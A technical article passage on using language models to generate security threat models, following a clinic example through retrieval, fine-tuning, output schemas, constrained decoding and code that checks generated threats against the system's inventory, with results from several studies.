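In *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Elsharef, Zeng and Gu (2024) kept product information separate from security knowledge. Their tool answered design questions from the product's design documents and security questions from records in the US National Vulnerability Database. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes a source of purely general security knowledge for car makers, a database that links each attack pattern in the public CAPEC catalogue to STRIDE categories. *LLMs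 for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) makes a similar distinction in monitoring computer users, between the reports of attacks elsewhere that most security tools retrieve and the same user's past behaviour, which its method retrieves for comparison.

The design note can support the claim that the appointment API (P2) sends emails through an outside provider (E2). A catalogue entry can support the claim that attackers forge emails from clinics, but not claims about which mail servers this clinic runs.

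The clinic doesn't need to retrieve its system facts, because all nine rows of the inventory fit in every prompt. A large system's inventory may not fit, so the relevant rows would have to be found by search. If the search misses a row, the model may treat a real component as absent.

### One clinic query, step by step

Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, describe a typical process, which their tool uses to find privacy threats in AI systems.

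1. **Split.** Software cuts the documents into short passages. Elsharef and colleagues used 500 characters, with an overlap of 20 between neighbouring passages.
2. **Index.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Search.** The same model turns the query into a vector, and software finds the passages with the closest vectors. PriMod4AI keeps the top seven.
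4. **Insert.** Software places those passages in the prompt, next to the task and the description of the system.
5. **Generate.** The language model writes the threats.

A common measure of closeness between a query vector q and a passage vector d is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

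Suppose the clinic's team asks the tool for threats to the page request from a patient's browser to the web server (F1), and the tool keeps the three highest-scoring passages. The scores here are made up.

| Passage | Source | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who steals a session identifier can act as the logged-in user. | Attack catalogue | 0.82 |
| The clinic's web server keeps patients' session identifiers in a Redis cache without a password. | Threat model of another clinic | 0.79 |
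| A flaw in version 2 of a certain web server lets an attacker read files. | Vulnerability record | 0.71 |
| An attacker sends patients a forged appointment email. | Attack catalogue | 0.48 |

The passage about the other clinic ranks high because it mentions a clinic, patients and a web server. The search measures similarity of meaning and doesn't check whether this clinic has a cache. Once the passage is in the prompt, the model can easily take "the clinic's web server" to mean P1 and write the Redis threat.

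This version of the mistake is harder to catch than one from the model's training, because a reviewer who checks where the cache came from will find a real document about a real clinic. The vulnerability record causes a similar problem, because the inventory doesn't list P1's web server product.

Searching by keyword has the same weakness. Elsharef and colleagues searched the vulnerability database with keywords extracted from each design document. The searches returned from 1,000 to more than 36,000 of the database's roughly 231,000 records. Most records in the larger sets must have concerned products that the design didn't use.

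### Reusing past threat models

Past threat models are probably the riskiest general source, because they describe a whole system in the form the language model has to produce. Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed retrieving them in ThreMoLIA, their April 2025 design for threat modelling of applications with built-in language models.

One component would fill a database with the application's requirements, design documents and diagrams, along with earlier threat models of the same application or similar projects. A search would pick relevant documents, and another component would combine them with the user's request. A final component would check the threat model's format and quality.

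A search could return either system facts or other projects' threat models, because both would be in the same database. Jedrzejewski and colleagues expected that choosing relevant documents would be difficult, and warned that too much text could bury important details. They also noted that language models tend to be biased toward text written by other models. If an AI-written threat model in the database contained an invented cache, this bias could make the cache more likely to appear in later threat models.

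They had tested very little of this when they published. In their only trial, they described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo without using the database. The reply let them choose whether to analyse the whole system or one component, and which list of threats to follow. The trial did not cover retrieval, the quality checks or the use of past threat models, and they had only planned a comparison with existing tools. Adamov and colleagues' later test on a practice banking application measured how many known vulnerabilities ThreMoLIA found, so it doesn't show whether retrieved threat models add parts from other systems.

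### Extra material and invented details in detection rules

The most direct count of foreign details comes from *Beyond the Syntax*, where AI wrote detection rules for Snort, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. A rule can specify addresses, ports and text to look for.

The study ran 27 open models locally, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a network's layout and the known vulnerabilities of its devices. The six scenarios covered two artificial networks and four versions of a real one, two of which also included proof-of-concept attacks. Each model ran 30 times on each scenario. The runs produced 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 had valid syntax. Eight models produced no candidates.

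The study counted 2.81% of rules as hallucinated without this material and 12.91% with it. These rules contained addresses from outside the context more often than vulnerabilities from outside it. The study did not count standard placeholders or vulnerabilities logically linked to those in the context as hallucinations.

The paper gives three possible reasons:

- The extra text gives a model more vulnerabilities and demonstrations to confuse.
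- Some demonstrations contain sample addresses or ports, which a model may copy without adapting them to the network.
- The demonstrations encourage more specific rules, but models struggle to turn them into the right fields.

A copied sample address is the closest parallel to the Redis cache, since both are details of someone else's system.

The rise is only a correlation. The material lengthened the average prompt from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000, and the vulnerabilities may have differed too, because the researchers built the scenarios according to whether each vulnerability had a matching demonstration. A better test would keep the vulnerabilities and prompt length fixed, replace the sample addresses with placeholders, and count again. Even then, the result would apply to detection rules, where a wrong address is not the same as an invented component.

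The material also raised the average share of rules with valid syntax from 67.23% to 74.83%, so leaving out all general knowledge would mean losing this benefit.

### Comparisons with and without retrieval

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison in threat modelling. Its tool draws attack graphs for cars, using a collection built from 12,786 vulnerability records and 140 incident documents. The researchers chose four well-documented attacks on real cars and had eight models reconstruct each one ten times. They removed reports of the target attack from the collection and hid the car's make and model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the feasibility of the attack paths out of 100.

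| Target | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee | 33.9 | 38.6 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 47.1 | 41.6 |
| Nissan Leaf | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| BMW i3 | 66.4 | 70.6 |
| All four | 46.6 | 47.8 |

The overall difference is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Pi and colleagues conclude that the quality and coverage of the collection matter more than the search method. That is hard to reconcile with the last column, where the models did just as well without a collection. They may have learned enough about these attacks in training, since the attacks are well known to security researchers.

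In the runs with retrieval, 76.9% of the graphs contained at least one invented element, such as a false vulnerability identifier, a protocol that doesn't exist or a network detail that isn't in the car's description. The rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95.0% for Qwen3-Coder. Pi and colleagues don't give the rate for the runs without retrieval, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval increased or reduced it.

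They also infer from the graphs' average precision score of 9.81 out of 20 that about half of the details had no traceable source. But each graph started with 10 points, gained points for accurate details and lost them for invented ones, so an average near 10 means the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Retrieval had a clearer benefit in a related task. *RAVEN* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 32B to classify web traffic as malicious or not, with 400 samples for each of three kinds of attack. For template injection, in which an attacker inserts code into the templates a website uses to build pages, the F1 score was 0.84 without retrieval, 0.89 with it, and 0.92 when a model also filtered out irrelevant passages. For cross-site scripting, a more recognisable attack, all three versions scored 0.99. Retrieving general knowledge seems to help most where the model's own knowledge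 is weak, although each result comes from a single run.

*CyberRAG* (2025) found that a model judge rated explanations of attacks higher when the model writing them had used retrieval. The ratings covered completeness and accuracy as well as grounding, so they don't measure invented details separately.

Elsharef and colleagues asked Llama 2, a much older model, 72 questions about 12 design documents, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the average answer fell from 253 words to 74, and the model sometimes replied that the documents did not contain the answer. It still expanded "MTKs" as "Migration Trust Anchors" instead of "Migration Transport Keys". The paper does not count such errors.

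*AegisShield* (2025) reports that its tool, which draws on vulnerability records and a feed of current threats, gave made-up attack-pattern identifiers to 93 of the 8,100 threats it generated (1.15%). That rate is low, but it covers only one kind of invention, which a lookup in the catalogue would catch. The lookup would miss a threat that attaches a real identifier to a cache the clinic doesn't have.

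None of these studies counts invented components both with and without retrieval. The evidence supports using retrieval to supply missing attack knowledge, but not relying on it to keep a threat model faithful to the configuration.

### Separate fields and filtered records

A prompt can at least make clear which text describes the clinic. One field, labelled "System facts", would hold the inventory, and another, labelled "General knowledge from other systems", would hold the retrieved passages. The instructions would let the model take attack methods from the second field, but not components, connections or settings.

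PriMod4AI's prompt has separate fields of this kind, and the model must label each threat with the knowledge base it came from. In one example, the tool reported "Unencrypted Data Transfer" for a flow in a face-recognition system and gave LINDDUN, a catalogue of privacy threats, as the source. That label is not evidence that the flow lacks encryption.

Savaliya and colleagues had no list of correct answers for the full range of threats their tool covers, so they measured how often two models agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for the face-recognition system and 0.69 for a self-driving car. They call the first result a sign of "largely non-hallucinatory reasoning". But both models used the same knowledge bases, so they could have agreed on a detail that isn't part of the system.

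Labels also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. GARAGE's prompt puts the car's layout and the retrieved knowledge under separate headings, yet most of its graphs contained invented details.

It is safer to remove unsuitable passages before the model reads them. Ordinary code can compare the products and components that a passage names with the inventory. For the clinic query, it would treat the top three passages as follows:

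| Passage | Match in the inventory | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen session identifier | Names no product or foreign component | Insert |
| Another clinic's Redis cache | None | Leave out, and ask whether the clinic has a cache |
| Flaw in version 2 of a web server | P1 is a web server, but its product and version are missing | Hold until someone confirms them |

RAVEN uses a model to filter passages by whether they would help analyse the suspected attack. A passage about stealing sessions from Redis would pass this filter even if the system doesn't use Redis, because the method is relevant. GARAGE comes closer to filtering by the system's components, since part of its search starts from the control units and protocols in the car's description.

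Some passages combine a useful method with a component from another system. The team could rewrite these when it builds the collection, replacing "the Redis cache" with "the place where the server keeps sessions". GARAGE also rewrites its source material, but it instructs the model to keep the exact names of components. This makes passages easier to trace but leaves the names of other systems' components in the text.

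### Testing what each threat requires

A precondition is something that must be true for an attack to work. If the model lists each threat's preconditions, a reviewer can check them against the inventory one at a time. This example assumes that the administrator has confirmed that the component list is complete but has not confirmed the components' settings.

| Threat | Precondition | Evidence | Result |
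|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies sessions from Redis | The clinic has a Redis cache | No such row | False |
| | The cache does not require a password | None | Unknown |
| An attacker uses a stolen session identifier | The web server accepts requests from the internet | F1 | True |
| | The web server recognises patients by session identifiers | Not stated | Unknown |

If any precondition is false, the reviewer rejects the threat. If all are true, the reviewer keeps it. If none is false but some are unknown, the reviewer keeps it as a conditional threat, with a question for the administrator. The reviewer therefore rejects the Redis threat but keeps the general threat of a stolen session.

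RAVEN includes a similar test. Before the tool suggests a fix, a model identifies the service under attack and judges whether its version and configuration could be vulnerable. If not, the tool stops and explains why. However, the prompt allows only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which would force a guess about the many clinic settings marked "not stated". A third answer, "unknown", would avoid that. Pironti and colleagues have not yet measured how well this step works, and they warn that any outdated or missing detail in the system description will carry through to the advice.

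When GARAGE extracts events from incident reports, it records the conditions before and after each attacker action. A clinic tool could store these conditions in its attack catalogue, so that the model wouldn't have to work out the preconditions each time.

Each claim about the clinic should cite an inventory row, and each claim about an attack method should cite the retrieved passage. Pi and colleagues value retrieval because it lets auditors trace an attack step to a vulnerability record or report. That source can show that an attack worked on another car, but an analyst needs the description of the car being modeled to confirm that it has the same part.

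With both kinds of citation, the clinic threat might read:

> **Spoofing.** If the web server (P1) recognises patients by session identifiers, an attacker who steals a patient's identifier could act as that patient. Requests reach P1 from the internet (F1). **Method:** Attack catalogue, session theft. **Question:** How does P1 recognise a patient who has logged in?

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds security knowledge to the model by training it further on examples. The prompt then needs no retrieved passages, so it can't contain another clinic's threat model.

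*ThreatModeling-LLM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tried this for banks. The researchers used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool to draw diagrams of 50 banking systems and list their threats. GPT models proposed safeguards and matched them to codes in NIST 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, and experts reviewed the results. The researchers trained models on 40 of the systems and tested them on the other 10.

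They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a small adjustment from two narrow matrices, A and B:

W_new = W + α × AB

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment. Because A and B contain far fewer numbers than W, training needs less computing power.

The main measure compared the control codes that a model listed with the correct ones:

Accuracy = codes in both lists ÷ codes in either list

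Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.69 with fine-tuning and a better prompt. How much fine-tuning contributed is unclear, because the paper gives 0.36 as the original model's score in one place and as the score after fine-tuning alone in another. Elsewhere, it reports a score above 0.6 for the fine-tuned model. The study also did not measure invented components, and a model could choose the correct control code for a threat to a database that the bank doesn't have.

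Training a model on a field doesn't teach it which components a particular system has. Training adjusts the weights to fit many examples, so it mostly strengthens what those examples share. If 36 of 40 clinics in the training data had a session cache, the model would learn to expect one. When it then analysed a clinic without one, only the prompt could show that the cache was missing, and the training might have made the model more likely to add it.

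Different training data could reduce this problem. A team could pair two nearly identical clinics, one with a cache and one without, each with a threat list that fits its inventory. The model would then have to read the inventory to get both right. Xu and colleagues' experiment with research papers gives some reason to expect this to help. In that experiment, training that pointed to the deciding passage made a small model less likely to keep outdated answers.

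A team could also train a model on the clinic's own configuration, but every change to the system would make the model out of date. Editing a row of the inventory is quicker than retraining, and the administrator can see exactly what changed.

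## Restricting what the model can write

A team can limit what a model writes about a system, regardless of what the model has learned about other systems. The weakest limit is an instruction in the prompt, and the strongest is software that blocks words while the model is writing.

### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt for the clinic might contain four rules:

- Refer only to elements in the inventory, using their identifiers.
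- Quote the inventory row that supports each claim about the clinic.
- Write "none found" if the inventory supports no threat.
- List as many or as few threats as the inventory supports.

A reviewer can compare the claim with the quotation, and the model can answer "none found" instead of guessing. A model may give that answer too often, so the reviewer should check those answers as well. Any sample threat in the prompt should use placeholders such as "component A", because a model could copy the name of a specific technology into the threat model of a system that doesn't use it. ASTRAL's prompt, for example, includes a sample attack tree that names OAuth2, a standard for granting access to accounts.

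Rahmanian and colleagues tested similar rules, based on the error types they had found in class diagrams. They chose 13 systems from different fields, such as insurance and healthcare, each with a reference diagram that experts had checked. Three models, all based on Qwen3, drew the diagrams under three conditions:

- **Plain prompt.** One sentence told the model that it was an assistant that creates class diagrams.
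- **Rules.** The model had to quote the requirements to justify every class, and could state quantities only where the text supported them. The prompt barred unsupported classes and relationships. It also told the model to reread the requirements for anything it had missed.
- **Rules and review.** The model then looked for differences between its reasoning and the finished diagram code.

The table gives the average F1 scores out of 100.

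| Model | Plain prompt | Rules | Rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules raised the score by 4.0 points on average. The review lowered it for two models and raised it for one. This is not very surprising, because the review compared the diagram with the model's reasoning, and a class the model invented while reasoning would appear in both.

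The gain is harder to interpret than it looks because F1 combines correctness (the share of the diagram's contents that belong there) and completeness (the share of the required contents that appear).

F1 = 2 × correctness × completeness ÷ (correctness + completeness)

Suppose one model lists the clinic's nine elements and adds a cache that isn't there. Its correctness is 9/10 and its completeness is 1, so it scores 0.95. Another model lists eight of the nine elements and adds nothing, so it scores 0.94. The scores are almost the same, although only the first list contains an invented element.

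Some of the 4 points may therefore come from fewer omissions, especially since the rules included an instruction to reread the requirements. The plain prompt was also so short that almost any careful instructions might have improved on it. Relationships scored lower than classes and attributes for every model under all three conditions.

Instructions are easy to add and worth including, but a model can ignore them. They make errors less likely without guaranteeing anything about the output. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the same point about worked examples, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*.

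### Letting code choose the subject

A team can have ordinary code, instead of the model, decide what each threat is about. STRIDE has a method that suits this.

According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, the company's teams used to check each part of a diagram for every category of threat, such as spoofing and tampering. They found this too haphazard, and then noticed that some categories apply only to some types of element. For example, a data store has no privileges, so elevation of privilege doesn't apply to it. Microsoft calls the resulting method STRIDE per element.

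Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, give the usual table, which the last two columns here apply to the clinic.

| Element type | Categories that apply | Clinic elements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External party | Spoofing, repudiation | E1, E2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Process | All six | P1, P2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | F1, F2, F3, F4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
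| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | D1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The total is 4 + 12 + 12 + 3 = 31 questions. Without the table, nine elements and six categories would give 54.

A program can work through the 31 pairs and send the model one question at a time, such as "How could an attacker tamper with F3, the database query from P2 to D1?", along with the relevant inventory rows. The model can answer with a threat or with "none found". It can't make a Redis cache the subject of a threat, because none of the questions are about one. The program always includes F4 in its questions, so the model can't skip the email provider.

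The count of 31 leaves out repudiation for the data store D1. Microsoft's post applies repudiation to data stores because a store may hold logs, and an attacker might flood a log with entries to hide what happened. OWASP's *Threat generation*, part of the manual for the Threat Dragon tool, does too. The clinic's inventory doesn't state that D1 holds logs, so 31 is a reasonable count. If the administrator confirms that D1 records who changed each appointment, the team should add a 32nd question.

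The other choice is how to treat F2 and F3, which stay inside the clinic's boundary. A team that assumed such flows were secure would drop six questions and ask only 25. Hernan and colleagues would keep those questions at a lower priority, because the boundary may be in the wrong place. In their example, a database that seems to be on the same machine as the program using it might be on a remote one.

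Larger systems need many more questions. The same table gives 166 questions for the 46 elements of the market-reporting system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed. A program can easily ask that many, but someone has to read the answers.

Going element by element can also miss threats that involve several elements, a caveat that *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports from a study that applied STRIDE to power-grid monitoring equipment. Hernan and colleagues add that combining systems often breaks the assumptions behind each one. At the clinic, the developers of P1 might assume that P2 checks who owns an appointment, while the developers of P2 assume that P1 already has. Each process looks fine alone, so the program could also ask a question about each connected pair of components, such as "What does P2 rely on P1 to check?"

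### Rule-based tools

Some tools generate threats without a language model. The user draws a data flow diagram in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool or OWASP Threat Dragon, or describes the system in a Python script for pytm. Each tool then applies fixed rules to the system's elements.

*ISADM* (2025), which concerns threats to the financial sector, summarises the output of Microsoft's tool as a list of element identifiers under each STRIDE category, with 6 external parties and 10 processes under spoofing. *ThreatForest* describes Threat Dragon's suggestions as "canned" threats that depend on an element's type and on whether data crosses a trust boundary. According to OWASP, users of an older version of Threat Dragon select an element and press a button to generate threats.

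These tools can't add a cache to the clinic, because they only combine ready-made text with elements the user supplied. The same limitation makes the threats generic. For D1, a rule might produce "An attacker could change data in the database", which is true of any database and omits that a changed appointment could leave a patient without treatment. Ready-made text can also include details that don't fit a real element, such as an attack on a type of database the clinic doesn't use.

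The two approaches work well together. The rules determine the element and the category, and the language model explains how the attack might happen at this clinic and why it would matter. But the model could invent any of the specific details that make the explanation useful.

### Output schemas

A schema is a description of the form that an answer must take. It lists the fields and the values that each one accepts. The clinic's program could use this one:

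| Field | Filled in by | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Code | One of the nine identifiers |
| Category | Code | One of the six STRIDE categories |
| Starting point of the attack | Model | One of the nine identifiers |
| Supporting row | Model | One of the nine identifiers |
| Description | Model | Any text |

Software can check a finished answer against the schema and ask the model to try again if it doesn't fit. It can also enforce the schema while the model writes. Scotti and colleagues note that GPT and Gemini offer structured output of this kind in JSON, a text format made up of named fields.

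### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break a set format or list. The software sets the model's probability for every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, express this with a formula, which in simplified notation is:

P′(x) = P(x) ÷ Z if token x is allowed, and 0 if it is not

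Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the program prompts the model to explain how an attacker could pose as a patient (E1). The model has generated reasoning in which the attacker steals a session identifier, and it must now name the starting point of the attack. For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token.

| Name | Before | Allowed? | After |
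|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 0.45 | No | 0 |
| Database | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 ÷ 0.55 = 0.545 |
| API | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 ÷ 0.55 = 0.455 |

The model no longer mentions a cache, but it still assumes that the attacker can steal stored session identifiers. It now places them in the appointments database, D1, although nothing in the inventory shows that D1 holds any. This is worse than the original mistake because a reviewer could check for the cache and find that it didn't exist, whereas D1 does exist, so the new threat looks grounded.

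Real names usually take several tokens, which causes a further problem. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that the software considers only the next token, not where the sentence is heading. Suppose the schema accepted the inventory's names instead of its identifiers, and the only names starting with "web" were "web server" and "web client". A model about to write "web cache" could write "web", but would then have to finish with "server" or "client". Short identifiers such as P1 make this less likely.

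### Why the list needs an "unlisted" option

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking tokens doesn't lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer is on the list of allowed answers. Rescaling divides the answer's original probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability rises or stays the same. If the list leaves out the correct answer, the model can't give it.

In the cache example, the correct answer is that the attack depends on something outside the inventory. The schema needs a value for that, such as "unlisted". The program can then keep the answer out of the threat list and turn it into a question for the administrator: "Where does the web server keep session identifiers?"

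The prompt also has to explain this option. Rescaling keeps the allowed tokens' probabilities in the same proportion to one another, so a word that the model was very unlikely to write will usually remain unlikely. Lee and colleagues found a related problem when they enforced a format without describing it in the prompt. The models produced incoherent text, so they left that combination out of their experiments.

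Restricting answers to plausible values can improve accuracy when the list is right. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several names, and compared a rule that enforced only the format with one that also required the right number of letters. The second rule brought more consistent gains, of up to 17.4%. But the correct answer always met that rule, so these puzzles included no case like the missing cache.

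### Free text

Even a perfect list restricts only the fields that use it. This answer fits the clinic's schema:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | E1 |
| Category | Spoofing |
| Starting point of the attack | P1 |
| Supporting row | F1 |
| Description | An attacker reads a patient's session identifier from the Redis cache behind the web server. |

No list of forbidden words could cover every component the clinic doesn't have. Blocking "Redis", for example, wouldn't help much, because the model could write "Memcached", "in-memory store" or "the place where sessions are kept" instead.

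A stricter schema could replace the description with a sentence with gaps, such as "An attacker who controls [element] could [action] by using [data flow]", and supply a list of values for each gap. The model then couldn't name a cache anywhere. But someone would have to write the list of actions in advance, and the results would be nearly as generic as those of a rule-based tool. The model could still combine real elements in ways that make no sense.

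For most teams, a short free-text description is a better compromise. The schema can include a separate field that lists assumptions one at a time, so that an assumption like "the web server keeps sessions in a cache" doesn't end up in the middle of a long sentence. Someone still has to compare the text with the inventory.

### When models choose their own labels

In a Carleton University study, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight small models descriptions of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The prompt named the six categories and asked for labels without explanations, but nothing forced the models to answer from that list.

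The 52 configurations differed in which model they used, whether the prompt included examples, how the model chose tokens and, where possible, whether they used the model's chat template. A chat template is the markup that separates instructions from a user's message.

Some models returned labels from outside STRIDE, such as the names of network interfaces or unrelated security terms. One model's output described two phone identifiers as if they were threats and included a note that neither belonged to STRIDE. Other models produced contradictory labels, code or nothing at all. One cited a telecommunications standard that the researchers couldn't find.

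The researchers counted all answers without a usable label as invalid. They ran each configuration in one of two ways. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so one run per threat is enough. In sampling, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the researchers ran each threat ten times. Their published rates work out to these totals:

| Model size | Invalid answers, greedy decoding | Invalid answers, sampling |
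|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 of 84 (1.2%) | 32 of 840 (3.8%) |
| 3 billion parameters | 5 of 36 (13.9%) | 52 of 360 (14.4%) |
| 1 billion parameters | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | 116 of 360 (32.2%) |

Model size affected the rate of invalid answers much more than sampling did. The increase among the largest models came mostly from a single configuration, which produced 25 of the 32 invalid answers. The invalid rate rose from 17% with greedy decoding to 70% with sampling in one configuration, and fell from 50% to 40% in another. But each configuration had only six greedy answers, so one invalid answer changes the greedy rate by 17 points. Smaller models also tended to choose different categories from one run to the next.

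None of the models' answers expressed uncertainty, but the prompt didn't offer that option. The researchers counted "none" as invalid, which was fair in their test because every threat belonged to at least one category. A clinic program that allows "none found" has to treat it as valid.

Constrained decoding would have removed the labels from outside STRIDE, but it wouldn't have made the remaining labels correct. The best configuration produced no invalid answers and still got 10 of its 36 yes-or-no decisions wrong. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably follow such instructions much better. The clinic's program avoids the problem by choosing the category itself.

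### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Restrictions might also make a model's answers worse. A model that has to fill in a form while working out how an attack would succeed may do less reasoning. Several studies from 2026 tested this, mostly with maths and logic problems, and reached different conclusions about the cause.

Lee and colleagues compared free-form answers with four formats, including JSON. Asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six models with downloadable weights by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement.

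Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on hard maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Free-form reasoning | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Fan concludes that requiring a format reduces a model's performance only slightly on tasks it can manage, but substantially on tasks near its limit. Even Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

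Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study and none in Lee and colleagues' study. The schemas probably explain much of the difference. For maths problems, Lee and colleagues asked only for the reasoning and the answer, while Fan asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan attributes the drop mainly to the many responses that reached the length limit before they were complete. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini also did better with fewer requirements, scoring 60% in free text, 51% when it only had to produce valid JSON, and 34% with the full set of fields. A threat-modelling schema should therefore have few fields and leave plenty of room for the answer.

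There is less agreement about constrained decoding itself. Nguyen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, in the same format, with and without constrained decoding, and found that accuracy was consistently as good or better with it. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that constrained decoding caused most of the loss in accuracy. It reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

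Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a similar problem in a very small model that had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when software enforced the schema. Every entry had a valid form in both cases. For example, the model booked 180 minutes when the request was for a 30-minute meeting. A calendar would accept that entry, just as a threat-modelling tool would accept a threat with the wrong element.

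These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model. An average can hide a severe failure. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 percentage points on maths problems when software enforced XML, another structured format, but lost no accuracy with JSON. With XML, it wrote placeholders where the calculations should have been. A team should test its own model on a few known systems, with and without enforcement, before relying on enforcement.

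The studies agree more closely on a remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text and then fill in the form. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. When Lee and colleagues compared it with writing directly in the format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2.

Formatting the answers in a separate step would increase the clinic's requests to the model from 31 to 62. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that uses less computation, in which the model reasons freely and the software starts enforcing the format only when the reasoning ends. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer.

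None of these studies tested threat modelling, where free reasoning has its own drawback. The model may write about a Redis cache in its notes and then assign the threat to the database because the form accepts only the clinic's elements. The form therefore still needs its "unlisted" option, and the program should keep the notes out of the threat list.

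## Checking the output against the configuration

Every field in a threat's form can be correct while its free text still describes a Redis cache that the system doesn't have, so the team also has to check the finished text. A verifier, which is ordinary program code that accepts or rejects model output by fixed rules, can do much of this checking. It gives the same result every time it runs on the same threat.

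### The checks in order

The program starts by listing every claim about the system in the threat. Fields with set values are easy to read, but prose is harder. Code can find details with a fixed form, such as network addresses and vulnerability numbers, by their pattern. *Beyond the Syntax* counted invented details of these kinds and called them "easy-to-detect". Component names have no fixed form, and a search for the inventory's accepted names will find "web server" but miss "session cache", which isn't on the list.

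One solution is to have a second model list every component, connection and safeguard that a threat mentions, quoting the exact words. Code can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the threat. The second model may miss something, so the program should also search the threat for common product names and for words such as "cache", "queue" and "gateway".

The program then looks up each name in the inventory, ignoring capitalization and plurals. If the text gives a name and an identifier together, both must match the same row. For example, "the session cache (D1)" fails because D1 is a valid identifier but "session cache" is not an accepted name for it.

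The third check is whether each claimed connection exists. A program can store the clinic's flows as an adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 wherever a flow joins two components. In this matrix, every flow counts as two-way because a request usually gets a reply.

| | E1 | P1 | P2 | D1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **P2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
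| **D1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **E2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 0 where P1 meets D1 means the web server has no direct flow to the database. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) describes similar checks on practice networks written by a language model. Code tests the adjacency matrix and whether the firewall rules agree in both directions, and discards any network that fails. Those networks are made up, so the checks test whether each one is internally consistent, whereas the clinic's program has to compare the text with a real system.

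The fourth check follows each attack path from one component to the next. Pi and colleagues use a strict rule when they score attack paths on cars, which is that once a step fails, every later step fails too. A valid step scores 1, a partly valid step 0.5 and a broken step 0:

Completeness score = (sum of step scores ÷ number of steps) × 60

If the second of four steps is impossible, the path scores 1/4 × 60 = 15, even if the last two steps would be sound on their own. Pi and colleagues also deduct 10 points for an impossible crossing of a trust boundary and 5 for mismatched protocols. They use a model to judge the steps, but a program with a list of flows can test the connections without one.

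The fifth check looks up each claimed safeguard in the element's row. If the row reads "not stated", the program turns the claim into a question for the administrator and removes any "mitigated" status that depends on it.

Finally, the program accepts any threat that passes every check. If a threat has a wrong name or connection, the program returns it to the model for correction. If the model can't correct the threat, or if a safeguard has no source, the program sends the threat to a person.

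### One clinic threat

Suppose the model writes this:

> **Information disclosure.** An attacker who controls the web server (P1) queries the bookings database directly, copies patients' appointments and sends them out through the email provider. The attacker also reads session identifiers from the session cache. Encryption of the database limits the harm. **Status: mitigated.**

The checks give these results:
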